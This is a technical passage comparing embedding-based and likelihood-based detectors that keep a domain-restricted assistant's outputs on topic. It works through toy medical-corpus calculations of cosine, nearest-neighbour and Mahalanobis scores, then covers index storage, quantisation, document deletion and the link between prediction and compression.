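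*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that should discuss only railways. The software retrieves passages from the railway documents, averages their cosine similarity to the user's question, and refuses the question if the average is below 0.3. The first check in effect uses a nearest-neighbour score, since the retriever looks for the passages that best match the question. A second check, after the assistant has written its answer, uses a threshold of 0.5. Some encoders give even unrelated texts a cosine similarity above 0.5, so an operator who switches encoders has to set the thresholds again.

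### Four scores on a small corpus

A made-up corpus with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the common scores differ. The corpus belongs to a medical assistant and has four passages on drug doses, at (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1) and (4, -1), and four on diet, at (0, 5), (0, 3), (1, 4) and (-1, 4). The assistant produces three outputs. An in-domain note on a painkiller dose lies at (4, 0). An out-of-domain marinade recipe lies at (2, 2), between the two topics, because it combines quantities with food. An out-of-domain bakery price list lies at (4, 4).

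**Cosine similarity to the mean** compares the direction of an embedding $z$ with the direction of the corpus mean $\mu$:

$$\cos(z, \mu) = \frac{z \cdot \mu}{\|z\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

The mean of the eight passages is (2, 2). The dose note's similarity to the mean is $8/(4 \times 2.83) = 0.71$. The recipe and the price list point in the same direction as the mean, so their similarity is 1, the maximum.

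**The k-th nearest-neighbour distance** uses the individual passages:

$$d_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest corpus embedding. With $k = 2$, the dose note scores 1, because all four dose passages are at distance 1 from it. The recipe scores $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the price list scores 3. Researchers usually scale all embeddings to length 1 first, which makes a small distance equivalent to a high cosine similarity. The embeddings in this example are not scaled.

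**The Mahalanobis distance** takes into account how much the corpus varies in each direction. Ren and colleagues define it without a square root:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between them. For the eight passages,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & -4 \\ -4 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{4.25}\begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

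The dose note differs from the mean by (2, -2), so its distance is $(18 - 32 + 18)/4.25 = 0.94$. The price list differs by (2, 2), so its distance is $(18 + 32 + 18)/4.25 = 16$. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the corpus varies a great deal along the line from doses to diet and very little across it, so a deviation across the line counts for much more. The recipe lies on the mean and scores 0.

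**The relative Mahalanobis distance** subtracts the distance to a background distribution, which Ren and colleagues fit to a broad collection of web text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

Suppose the background has mean (6, 6), a variance of 16 in each coordinate and no covariance. $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is then the squared straight-line distance from (6, 6) divided by 16, which gives 2.5 for the dose note, 2 for the recipe and 0.5 for the price list.

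| Score | Dose note (in-domain) | Recipe (out-of-domain) | Price list (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the mean (low = foreign) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to second-nearest passage | 1 | 2.24 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0 | 16 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | -1.56 | -2 | 15.5 |

Only the nearest-neighbour distance ranks both foreign outputs as more foreign than the dose note. Cosine similarity to the mean ranks both incorrectly, and the two Mahalanobis scores rank the recipe incorrectly.

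### When a domain has several topics

The recipe escapes detection because the corpus mean lies where there are no corpus texts. A single mean and covariance describe one cloud of points, densest at its centre, but this corpus has two clouds with a gap between them. Darrin and colleagues identify this as the main drawback of the Mahalanobis distance. They plotted embeddings from translation models and found several clusters, with a mean that described none of them well. Classifier researchers avoid the problem by fitting a separate mean to each labelled category, but Darrin and colleagues argue that generated text has no obvious categories.

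Subtracting a background doesn't solve the problem in general. In the example, the relative distance would rank the recipe correctly if the background variance were 4 instead of 16, with scores of -8 for the recipe and -9.06 for the dose note. Subtraction works here only if the background varies less than the medical corpus along the line from doses to diet, where the corpus variance is 8.5. But an operator would expect text from the whole web to vary more than a medical corpus.

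Nearest neighbours avoid the problem because they don't require the corpus to have a particular shape, but the choice of $k$ still matters. There are only four dose passages, so with $k = 5$ the fifth neighbour of the dose note is a diet passage at distance 5. The recipe scores 3.61 and the price list 4.12, so the dose note looks the most foreign of the three. If $k$ is larger than the number of passages on a rare topic, good answers on that topic look foreign. A very small $k$ can instead let foreign outputs through. With $k = 1$, the detector can accept every output that resembles a single stray passage, such as the PubMedQA item on the lace plant.

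The operator can also find the clusters with a standard clustering algorithm and measure the distance to the closest one:

$$\mathrm{MD}_{\text{cluster}}(z) = \min_{c}\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of cluster $c$, and $\Sigma_w$ measures how much texts vary around the mean of their own cluster. In the example, the cluster means are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the variance within clusters is 0.5 in each direction. The dose note scores 0, the recipe 16 and the price list 32, so all three are in the right order. The operator has to choose the number of clusters, though the effect may be modest. When Li replaced a single Gaussian with mixtures of up to 16, the share of sentence pairs judged correctly rose from 83.0% to at most 84.9%, and with 16 it fell to 82.7%. Topics in a domain corpus may lie further apart than the clusters in Li's general English text,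 and a mixture would then help more.

Changing the measure of distance from the centre doesn't help by itself. Colombo and colleagues replace the Mahalanobis distance with a data depth, which measures how central a point is. They draw random directions, project the corpus and the new text onto each one, and find the share of corpus texts on either side of the new text. The depth is the smaller share, averaged over the directions. In almost any direction, half the passages in the example lie on each side of the recipe, so the recipe would get a depth of 0.5, the highest possible. Colombo and colleagues avoid this in their own classifiers by computing a separate depth for each category.

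Data depth avoids inverting the covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. Colombo and colleagues point out that the inversion takes a lot of computation in high dimensions and is numerically unreliable when there is little data. With 768 dimensions, a common size, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if the corpus has fewer than 769 passages. An operator with a small corpus would need to simplify the matrix or use nearest neighbours.

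### A likelihood over vectors

The Mahalanobis distance is a log-likelihood in disguise. Ren and colleagues and Li both note that it follows from the formula for a Gaussian distribution. In $d$ dimensions, the density at $z$ is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{MD}(z)\right)$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Taking the negative logarithm gives

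$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{MD}(z)$$

The first two terms are the same for every text. In the example they add up to 2.56, so the negative log-likelihood is 3.03 for the dose note, 2.56 for the recipe and 10.56 for the price list. A detector that rejects outputs with a high Mahalanobis distance is therefore rejecting outputs with a low likelihood under a single model, which is a Gaussian over vectors instead of a language model over tokens.

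Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, show that the nearest-neighbour distance also gives an estimate of density. If the $k$-th neighbour is at distance $r$, a ball of radius $r$ around the text contains about $k$ of the $n$ corpus texts, so the density is roughly $k/n$ divided by the volume of the ball. In the example, the ball is a circle with area $\pi r^2$, so the estimates are $2/(8\pi) = 0.080$ for the dose note and $2/(8 \times 5\pi) = 0.016$ for the recipe, five times lower.

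A language model assigns a probability to each exact wording, while a density over vectors pools all the texts that the encoder places in the same area. This largely solves the paraphrase problem described in the previous section, because a good encoder puts all 10,000 wordings of the blood-pressure result close together. But the detector can't use anything the encoder discards, and a Gaussian is a much cruder description of a corpus than a trained language model. Li mentions evidence that embeddings sometimes don't follow a Gaussian.

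Embeddings are also continuous, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument about changing coordinates applies to them directly. An invertible linear map of the space leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the covariance matrix changes with the vectors, but a nonlinear map can change it. Nearest-neighbour distances can change even under a linear map, if it stretches one direction more than another. Switching encoders changes the coordinates far more than such stretching does.

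### Ratios of distances

If a single likelihood over vectors has some of the same faults as one over tokens, a ratio might help here as well. The relative Mahalanobis distance already amounts to a log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians:

$$\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{RMD}(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma|}{|\Sigma_0|}$$

Here $p_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ belong to the background. Ren and colleagues describe a negative relative distance as relatively in-domain and a positive one as foreign. Because of the last term, however, the two densities are not equal at zero. In the example, they are equal at a relative distance of $\log(256/4.25) = 4.1$. Setting the threshold on held-out text avoids this problem.

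For outputs, Ren and colleagues fit the domain Gaussian to reference texts, such as summaries from the training data, and the background Gaussian to text that their model generates from web documents. They therefore don't need reference summaries for the web documents. Using generated text may also sharpen the contrast between the two Gaussians, because the model tends to write worse when its input is unfamiliar. But part of that contrast could come from differences between reference text and machine-written text in general. An operator who follows this design should set the threshold using the assistant's own in-domain answers, or the detector may reject them because they resemble machine-written text.

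Lin and Gu object that the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, like a single likelihood over tokens, implicitly treat foreign text as evenly spread. In their one-dimensional counterexample, in-domain and foreign points both follow Gaussians with mean 0, but the variance is 1 for in-domain points and 0.01 for foreign points. The in-domain density is higher at 0 than at 1, but nearly all foreign points lie close to 0, so the ratio of foreign to in-domain density is 10 at 0 and practically zero at 1. A detector that used only the in-domain density would accept a point at 0, where this ratio is highest.

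FLatS, their method, adds a second corpus $D_{\text{aux}}$ that stands for foreign text, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$S(z) = d_k(z; D) - \alpha\, d_k(z; D_{\text{aux}})$$

Here $D$ is the domain corpus and $\alpha$ scales the two distances to make them comparable. Lin and Gu use English Wikipedia as the second corpus, with $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. An output scores as foreign if it lies far from the domain corpus and close to Wikipedia.

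Suppose the second corpus in the small example has passages at (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The recipe and the price list each have two of these passages at distance 1, while the second-nearest passage to the dose note is at distance 3.61. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the dose note scores $1 - 1.80 = -0.80$, the recipe scores $2.24 - 0.5 = 1.74$ and the price list scores $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. The gap between the dose note and the recipe is about twice what it is with the plain nearest-neighbour distance.

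Lin and Gu derive the method from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, but the final score is only loosely a likelihood ratio. Their density formula implies that the log ratio should depend on $\log d_k(z; D) - \log d_k(z; D_{\text{aux}})$, whereas FLatS subtracts the distances themselves. An output at distance 0.2 from both corpora and one at distance 0.8 from both would have the same estimated ratio, but their FLatS scores with $\alpha = 0.5$ are 0.1 and 0.4.

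In Lin and Gu's tests on requests to digital assistants, FLatS still improved on the plain nearest-neighbour distance in all four collections. The AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.980 on SNIPS, but by about 0.01 or less on the other three. Lin and Gu had fine-tuned the encoder on labelled requests, which an operator with an unlabelled corpus could not do. Choosing $\alpha$ is also hard without off-topic examples. Wikipedia contains thousands of medical articles, so good medical answers would lie close to both corpora. If the dose note had two such articles at distance 1, its score would rise from -0.80 to 0.5, much closer to the recipe's score but still below it.

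### Practical advantages

A separate encoder needs only the finished text, so it works when the general model's supplier withholds token probabilities. The operator doesn't have to match the tokens of two models or retrain anything when the supplier replaces the general model. Detectors like that of Ren and colleagues lack this advantage because they take their embeddings from inside the general model. Darrin and colleagues point out that suppliers often offer models only through an interface that hides these embeddings, and designed their own detector to use output probabilities instead.

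Embeddings also help with informal answers because they tolerate rewording. A guide model trained on research abstracts might give "Come off the ibuprofen for a few days" a very low probability, but a good encoder should place it close to the same advice in formal prose. Like a small guide model, an encoder may still struggle to tell "this drug is safe in pregnancy" from "this drug is not safe in pregnancy".

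With nearest neighbours, the operator can look up the corpus texts behind a decision. If the detector accepts an answer about leaf cells and the closest passage is the one on the lace plant, the operator can delete that passage, and the change takes effect at once. If the detector wrongly rejects answers on a new drug, adding a few passages about it may be enough. With a guide model, either correction would require more training, and it would be harder to identify the training texts responsible. However, the operator must store the passages, and the index grows with the corpus.

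The closest text can be a poor explanation, though. Darrin and colleagues gave Catalan sentences to a system that translates Spanish and inspected the nearest reference sentences. Their detector also looks for the closest example, but it compares averaged token probabilities rather than embeddings. For a sentence that means "Australia isn't Austria", the closest Spanish sentence was "La vida no es fácil" ("Life isn't easy"), which shares only its grammatical form. For a sentence about working until ten at night, the closest was an idiom about passing off a cat as a hare. These matches would show an operator that the detector had found nothing similar, but not much about why.

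### What embeddings can miss

If all the passages in a medical corpus are formal English paragraphs, a formal paragraph on tax law may be closer to them in embedding space than a short, friendly answer about a headache, or an answer in Spanish. Vocabulary can also mislead. Ren and colleagues could not identify legal text as foreign to their translation system with any of the scores they tested. They suggest this may be because the legal text shared an unusually large part of its vocabulary, 48.8% of its words, with the training data.

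Fine distinctions of topic are harder still. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses a language model's internal vectors to decide whether a request belongs to a domain. The method passes the vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a list of about 16,000 features of which only a few are active, and keeps the ten most active features at each layer. Using only in-domain text, it counts how often each feature at one layer occurs with each feature at the next. It scores a request as out of domain if the request's feature pairs are rare in these counts. The method therefore computes a likelihood over internal features instead of tokens. Pairing features across layers worked better than treating each layer separately, with a mean AUROC of 0.916 instead of 0.845 in a simplified version.

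The method did badly on CLINC150 with the smaller of Shaheen and Mendelson's two models. CLINC150 is a collection of requests with 150 narrow purposes, from banking to car repair. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse, so many different purposes activate the same ones. An ordinary embedding could have the same problem. If an operator wants an assistant to discuss dialysis but not kidney transplants, the encoder may place the two too close together for any distance formula to separate them.

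*Fence* (2026) shows that off-topic requests from real users can be hard to detect. Its off-topic test set contains 154 acceptable and 46 off-topic user requests. A guardrail built on the embedding model Nomic-v1.5 classified 73% of them correctly, whereas accepting every request would have been correct 77% of the time. The guardrail's macro F1, which weights the two classes equally, was 0.54, compared with 0.44 for accepting everything. GPT-5.2, a much larger language model, reached only 0.45, and a small language model trained specifically for the task reached 0.66. Although the set is small and contains requests rather than outputs, these results suggest that a deployed product won't match the near-perfect detection Uppaal and colleagues achieved between separate collections, because its off-topic requests may resemble acceptable ones much more closely.

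Averaging token embeddings can hide an out-of-domain paragraph in a long output, just as averaging per-token likelihoods can. If 90% of an answer's tokens average (4, 0), like the dose note, and the other 10% average (4, 4), like the price list, the whole answer lies at (4, 0.4). Its distance to the second-nearest passage is 1.08, barely more than the dose note's distance of 1.

If the operator scores each passage of the output separately, the foreign paragraph scores 3, but each passage is another chance for a false rejection. If the detector wrongly rejects 5% of in-domain passages and the errors are independent, it rejects 40% of in-domain answers that are ten passages long. To keep the rate at 5% for the whole answer, the operator would have to set a threshold that wrongly rejects only about 0.5% of passages, which lets more off-topic passages through.

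## How much each method must store when the corpus is large

A nearest-neighbour detector keeps an index with a vector for every passage in the corpus, so the index grows with the corpus. A trained language model has a fixed number of parameters, so it takes up the same space whether its training corpus had a thousand passages or a billion. People who favour likelihoods can therefore argue that a large enough corpus makes the index too big to hold in memory but leaves the model the same size.

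In its standard form, the nearest-neighbour method stores an embedding for every item in the corpus. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) computed the embeddings of all their training images once and kept every one. For 50,000 images with 512 numbers each, this takes about 102 MB. They did not treat storage as an obstacle, and they cite earlier work on searching billions of images in milliseconds.

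### Where the two sizes cross

An embedding of 768 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes 3,072 bytes. Embeddings of the roughly 200,000 training answers in PubMedQA would take 0.61 GB, and embeddings of a billion passages would take 3.07 TB. Emde and colleagues' medical guide has 184 million parameters, which take 0.37 GB at 16 bits each. The embeddings take more space than the guide when the corpus has more than about 120,000 passages, as PubMedQA does.

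This comparison uses twice as many bits for each number in the vectors as for each model parameter. If both used 16 bits, the index would reach the model's size at 240,000 passages, and PubMedQA's index would be smaller than the model.

Emde and colleagues also trained two smaller medical guides, with 27.5 million and 60.3 million parameters (55 MB and 121 MB). For each guide, they measured how far the proven limit on an off-topic answer's probability fell below the general model's own probability for that answer. At a false rejection rate of 10%, the median gap was 24 orders of magnitude with the smallest guide, 35 with the middle one and 33 with the largest. They suspect the largest guide had begun to overfit the limited corpus. Larger guides did better on another measure, the false rejection rate at a given guarantee, but they describe the evidence that size helps as weak.

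Much of a small guide's size comes from its vocabulary table, which holds one vector per token. The guide for newsgroup posts has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens with 384 numbers each, so the table accounts for about 98 million of its 109.3 million parameters. In the Shakespeare guide, the table holds about 97% of the parameters. A smaller vocabulary could make such a guide much smaller, but its tokens would no longer match the general model's.

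Both methods also need a second model. For embeddings, this is an encoder such as RoBERTa-base, which Uppaal and colleagues used. It has about 125 million parameters and takes 0.25 GB at 16 bits, and counting it lowers the crossing point from 120,000 passages to about 38,000. For likelihoods, the second model is the general model, which takes no extra memory if the operator already runs it. If the operator rents it and has to load an open 8-billion-parameter model for the comparison, that model takes 16 GB, as much as 5.2 million uncompressed vectors.

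Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can take little more storage than keeping the base alone. Emde and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on newsgroup posts by training 10.4 million additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. An operator who fine-tunes this way can score a text with the additional parameters switched on and again with them switched off, so the second model adds only about 21 MB.

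A pretrained guide moves the crossing point the other way. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) start from Llama-3.2-1B instead of training a guide from scratch, because they expect most operators to have little domain text. The guide takes up at least 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter. They train it on 20,000 PubMedQA examples, whose vectors would take up 61 MB. For a corpus of that size, the likelihood method stores over 30 times as much as the index alone, or about six times as much as the index and encoder together.

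The guide's size is fixed once training ends, but an operator with a much larger and more varied corpus would want a larger guide. A common rule of thumb for training language models is 20 tokens of text per parameter. At 60 tokens per passage, a billion passages would suit a guide with 3 billion parameters, which takes 6 GB. That is still about 500 times smaller than the uncompressed index, though the guide's storage advantage is smaller against compressed indexes.

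### Compressing the vectors

The simplest way to shrink an index is to store each number less precisely. *The Faiss library* (2024), a paper on a widely used open-source package for vector search, describes scalar quantisers, which round each number separately, and binarisation, which reduces a vector to bits. A 768-number embedding takes 768 bytes at 8 bits per number and 96 bytes at one bit per number.

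Product quantisation goes further by rounding groups of numbers together. *Protriever* (2025), which describes a system for finding related proteins, uses it because holding every vector in memory would be prohibitively expensive. For a 768-number embedding, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Cut every vector into 64 pieces of 12 numbers each.
2. For each of the 64 positions, run k-means clustering on the pieces from a sample of the corpus and keep the 256 cluster centres.
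3. Replace each piece with the number of its nearest centre. A number from 0 to 255 takes 8 bits, so the whole vector becomes a code of 64 bytes.

The lists of centres take another 0.79 MB, whatever the size of the corpus. To score an output, the software cuts its embedding $z$ into the same 64 pieces and computes the squared distance from each piece to the 256 centres for that position. This gives a table of 16,384 distances. The distance to any stored passage is then approximately the sum of 64 entries from the table:

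$$\|z - z_i\|^2 \approx \sum_{m=1}^{64} \|z^{(m)} - c_i^{(m)}\|^2$$

Here $z^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th piece of the output's embedding, and $c_i^{(m)}$ is the centre that replaced the $m$-th piece of passage $i$.

At 64 bytes per vector, a billion passages take 64 GB, which fits in the memory of one large server. An eight-byte identifier for each passage adds 8 GB. PubMedQA's vectors take 13 MB, so the running example's index is now far smaller than the 0.37 GB guide, and is still smaller with the encoder included. Without the encoder, the index now reaches the guide's size at about 5.75 million passages instead of 120,000.

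The small corpus from the previous section shows how compression affects distances. Each embedding has two numbers, and we can treat each number as a piece with two centres. Across the eight passages, both the first and second numbers cluster around 4 and 0. All four dose passages become (4, 0) and all four diet passages become (0, 4), so each passage takes two bits to store.

| Output | Exact distance to second-nearest passage | Distance after compression |
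|---|---|---|
| Dose note (in-domain) | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe (out-of-domain) | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| Price list (out-of-domain) | 3 | 4 |

The compressed index keeps the order the same but changes the distances. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 would accept the recipe using the exact index and reject it using the compressed one. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the compressed index that will run in the live system.

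Most measurements of the accuracy lost to compression come from search. In *Optimizing Domain-Specific Image Retrieval* (2024), a benchmark on a small image collection, a product-quantised index took 0.24 MB and an HNSW graph index took 5.22 MB. HNSW links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links to find matches. Both indexes reached a precision of 0.984, though the compressed one answered fewer queries per second. *Protriever* warns that saving space this way can reduce search quality.

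A detector can tolerate more error than a search engine in identifying the nearest passage, because it only needs the approximate distance. Rounding errors should do little harm when off-topic text is far from the corpus, as a love poem is from medical prose. They could matter much more between close topics such as dialysis and transplants, where the gap may be no larger than the error.

### Keeping fewer vectors

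The operator can also keep only a random sample of the passages. If the sample is a tenth of the corpus, its nearest neighbour is about as far away as the tenth-nearest in the full index, so dividing $k$ by ten keeps the scores roughly comparable. Sampling makes the scores noisier and affects rare topics most. If the operator keeps one passage in a hundred, a topic with 50 passages has a 60% chance of disappearing from the index. The detector would then tend to reject good answers on that topic.

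Clustering the corpus and storing only the cluster centres avoids some of this bad luck. A hundred thousand centres take 0.31 GB, however many passages they replace. But k-means reduces the total squared distance over all passages, so it tends to place its centres in common topics and may merge a rare topic with a neighbouring one. The centre of a merged cluster can lie where there is no corpus text, like the recipe between doses and diet. Unless the operator also stores how many passages each centre replaced, a centre for one stray passage looks as well established as a centre for a thousand passages on blood pressure.

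### Storing a summary instead of an index

Once the operator has computed the mean and covariance matrix of the passage embeddings, the Mahalanobis distance needs only those two. With 768 dimensions, the matrix has 589,824 entries, which take 2.36 MB at 32 bits each. The mean adds 3 KB. An index of embeddings would exceed this total with 770 passages. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing each distinct entry once would nearly halve its size.

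| What the operator stores | 200,000 passages | 1 billion passages |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, 32 bits per number | 0.61 GB | 3.07 TB |
| Vectors, 8 bits per number | 0.15 GB | 0.77 TB |
| Vectors, 1 bit per number | 19 MB | 96 GB |
| Product-quantised codes, 64 bytes | 13 MB | 64 GB |
| Mean and covariance matrix | 2.4 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Guide model, 184 million parameters | 0.37 GB | 0.37 GB |

The sizes in the table exclude the encoder, the general model and the passage identifiers. Storage is an argument against nearest-neighbour methods, mainly uncompressed ones, but not against embeddings in general. The method with the smallest store uses embeddings, and its store is fixed in size, like a language model.

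Most of the variants described in the previous section also need little storage. The relative Mahalanobis distance needs a second mean and matrix for the background, so it takes 4.7 MB. Splitting the corpus into 100 clusters that share one matrix adds 0.3 MB of means. FLatS needs much more because it adds a second index for foreign text. An index of 20 million Wikipedia passages would take 61 GB uncompressed, even for a tiny domain corpus, though the operator could index only a sample.

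Discarding the passages can reduce accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain images. With the same network, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 37.94% of foreign images on average, and the nearest-neighbour detector 29.15%. The Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five foreign collections, but it accepted 67.73% and 83.50% of the images in the other two.

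On text, the loss depends on how close the foreign material is to the domain. In tests without fine-tuning, Uppaal and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances were almost equally good at separating newsgroup posts from other collections. With longer film reviews as the domain and short review sentences as foreign text, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.996, against 0.967 for nearest neighbours. But when the domain and foreign text came from the same news collection, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.550 while nearest neighbours reached 0.816, even though the Mahalanobis detector had category labels. An operator who needs to distinguish between similar topics therefore has a reason to keep the passages, and must then deal with the size of the index.

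### The cost of scoring an output

Besides memory, the detector needs computation for every output it checks. A language model performs about one multiplication per parameter for each token. For a 60-token answer, the 184-million-parameter guide therefore needs about 11 billion multiplications to score the text, while the 8-billion-parameter general model needed about 480 billion to write it. The guide adds a little over 2% to the computation. It can also process all 60 tokens at once, whereas the general model had to produce them one after another.

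The encoder needs about 5 billion multiplications for the same answer, because it looks up entries in its vocabulary table instead of multiplying by them. Comparing the resulting vector with all 200,000 PubMedQA vectors takes another 0.15 billion. Both detectors therefore need little computation in the running example, and the search adds almost none. The likelihood method needs much more if the operator has to run a second 8-billion-parameter model, because scoring would then take about as many multiplications as writing the answer did.

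Exact search becomes impractical long before a billion passages. A processor that reads 50 GB per second from memory can scan PubMedQA's 0.61 GB in about 12 milliseconds, but would need about a minute to scan the 3.07 TB for a billion passages. Product quantisation cuts this to 1.3 seconds. To go faster, the software can divide the corpus into clusters in advance, compare the output with the cluster centres and search only the closest clusters. If these contain 1% of the passages, the search takes about 13 milliseconds.

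These times match the published claims. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (2016), the HNSW paper, says that product quantisation can search a billion vectors in a few milliseconds with modest memory use. Sun and colleagues make the same claim about billions of images, although their own experiments used exact search over every vector.

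Searching only some clusters can make an output look further from the corpus than it is, but never closer, because a search that misses a true neighbour returns a more distant passage instead. This causes extra false rejections unless the operator sets the threshold using the same approximate search. That threshold will be looser and will let more off-topic text through.

Rejections can cost more than scoring. Emde and colleagues' system can draw a new answer from the general model whenever it rejects one, up to a limit of $T$ draws. If each draw has the same probability $\phi$ of rejection, the expected number of draws is

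$$\frac{1-\phi^T}{1-\phi}$$

With a limit of five draws, a medical question whose answers the detector rejects 10% of the time needs 1.11 draws on average, while an off-topic request with a 99% rejection rate needs 4.90. The requests that the system is supposed to turn away therefore need the most draws. Redrawing still helps legitimate users, since Emde and colleagues found that five draws roughly halved false rejections over much of the range they tested. Redrawing with an embedding detector would take the same number of draws at the same rejection rates.

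### Adding and deleting documents

A corpus changes as new drugs appear and authors retract papers, and a patient may demand that the operator delete a document. The operator can add a passage to an index or remove one immediately, and *The Faiss library* lists an operation for each.

Compression makes it harder to add passages. Faiss learns the cluster centres from a sample, on the assumption that later vectors will come from the same distribution. If the operator of a medical corpus adds a large amount of dentistry text, the old centres may fit it poorly, making the compressed distances less accurate until the operator learns new centres and re-encodes the corpus. Deleting a passage from a graph index is also difficult, because searches for other passages may run through it.

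A mean and covariance matrix are just as easy to update if the operator stores running sums:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top - \mu\mu^\top$$

To delete a passage, the operator embeds it again, subtracts its terms from both sums and reduces $n$ by 1. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if the passage had never been included.

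A guide model has no such operation, because every training text affects many parameters at once. The operator can add documents by training further, but this may weaken what the guide learned before. The clean way to delete a document is to retrain without it, which Zhang, Qian and colleagues say is too expensive for large systems that receive frequent deletion requests. Retraining is less of a problem for a small guide. If the guide trains in a couple of hours, like Emde and colleagues' medical guide, the operator could collect a month's changes and retrain overnight, though an urgent deletion would still have to wait for that run.

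Researchers on machine unlearning try to remove the influence of particular texts without full retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, continues training but lowers the probability of the unwanted texts instead of raising it. The quantity it minimises is $\log G(y)$, which has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing until it ruins the model. Negative preference optimisation replaces it with

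$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{G(y)}{G_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $G_0$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a positive setting. As $G(y)$ approaches zero, this term also approaches zero, so there is less and less to gain from lowering the probability further.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues use both methods to make a pretrained guide assign low probabilities to off-topic text, not to delete documents from it. An operator could try them for deletion, but a low probability does not prove that the document has stopped influencing the guide. Unlike suppressing off-topic text, lowering the probability of a withdrawn paper on statins may also lower the probability of other papers on statins, and the detector may then reject good answers about statins.

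With either method, most operators will also have to keep the corpus text so they can retrain a guide, re-embed the passages with a new encoder, or look up the passages behind a decision. A PubMedQA answer takes about 300 bytes as text, a tenth as much as its uncompressed vector, but a billion such answers would take 300 GB, over four times as much as their product-quantised codes. The detector doesn't read this text to compute a score, so the text can stay on disk, which is much cheaper than memory.

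## Recognising unseen in-domain text: what compression contributes

A useful detector has to accept medical text that did not exist when the operator collected the corpus. A lookup table that accepts only exact matches to corpus entries would block all out-of-domain outputs, but it would also reject almost every good answer, because an assistant rarely repeats a corpus text word for word.

People who favour likelihoods argue that a guide model can recognise unseen in-domain text because it is much smaller than a large corpus. It can't have stored all the texts, so it must have learned what they have in common. They treat the guide as a compressed form of the corpus, starting from a link between prediction and compression.

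### How a predictor compresses text

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link between probability and compression back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text with probability $p$, so a text with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits and a more probable text takes fewer. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain how any language model can come within two bits of this ideal using arithmetic coding.

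Suppose a model has only three tokens, "rest", "fluids" and an end marker, and the text is "fluids rest" followed by the marker. The software first divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the three tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for "fluids", divides that part according to the next set of probabilities, and repeats this through the end marker.

| Token in the text | Probabilities of "rest", "fluids", end | Interval kept |
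|---|---|---|
| "fluids" | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| "rest" | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| end marker | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.525 to 0.625 |

The final interval has a width of 0.1, which is the probability of the whole text. The software then picks a short string of bits for a range inside this interval. Binary fractions that begin 0.1001 lie between 0.5625 and 0.625, so the four bits 1001 are enough. The ideal length is $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits. A receiver with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions and choosing at each step the token whose part contains 0.5625.

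The average code length is also what training minimises. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, a model with a lower loss on a text can compress it into fewer bits. An operator who trains a guide on medical text is therefore building a compressor for medical text. Conversely, Delétang and colleagues turn gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a crude language model by assigning a probability of $2^{-\ell}$ to a text that it compresses to $\ell$ bits.

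This gives the log-likelihood ratio a second meaning:

$$\log_2\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} = \big(-\log_2 G(y)\big) - \big(-\log_2 L(y \mid x)\big)$$

The ratio is the number of extra bits needed to code an output with the guide instead of the general model. Emde and colleagues' detector worked best on their medical test answers with a threshold of 5.35 bits per token. At that threshold, it accepts a 40-token answer if the guide's code is at most 214 bits longer than the general model's.

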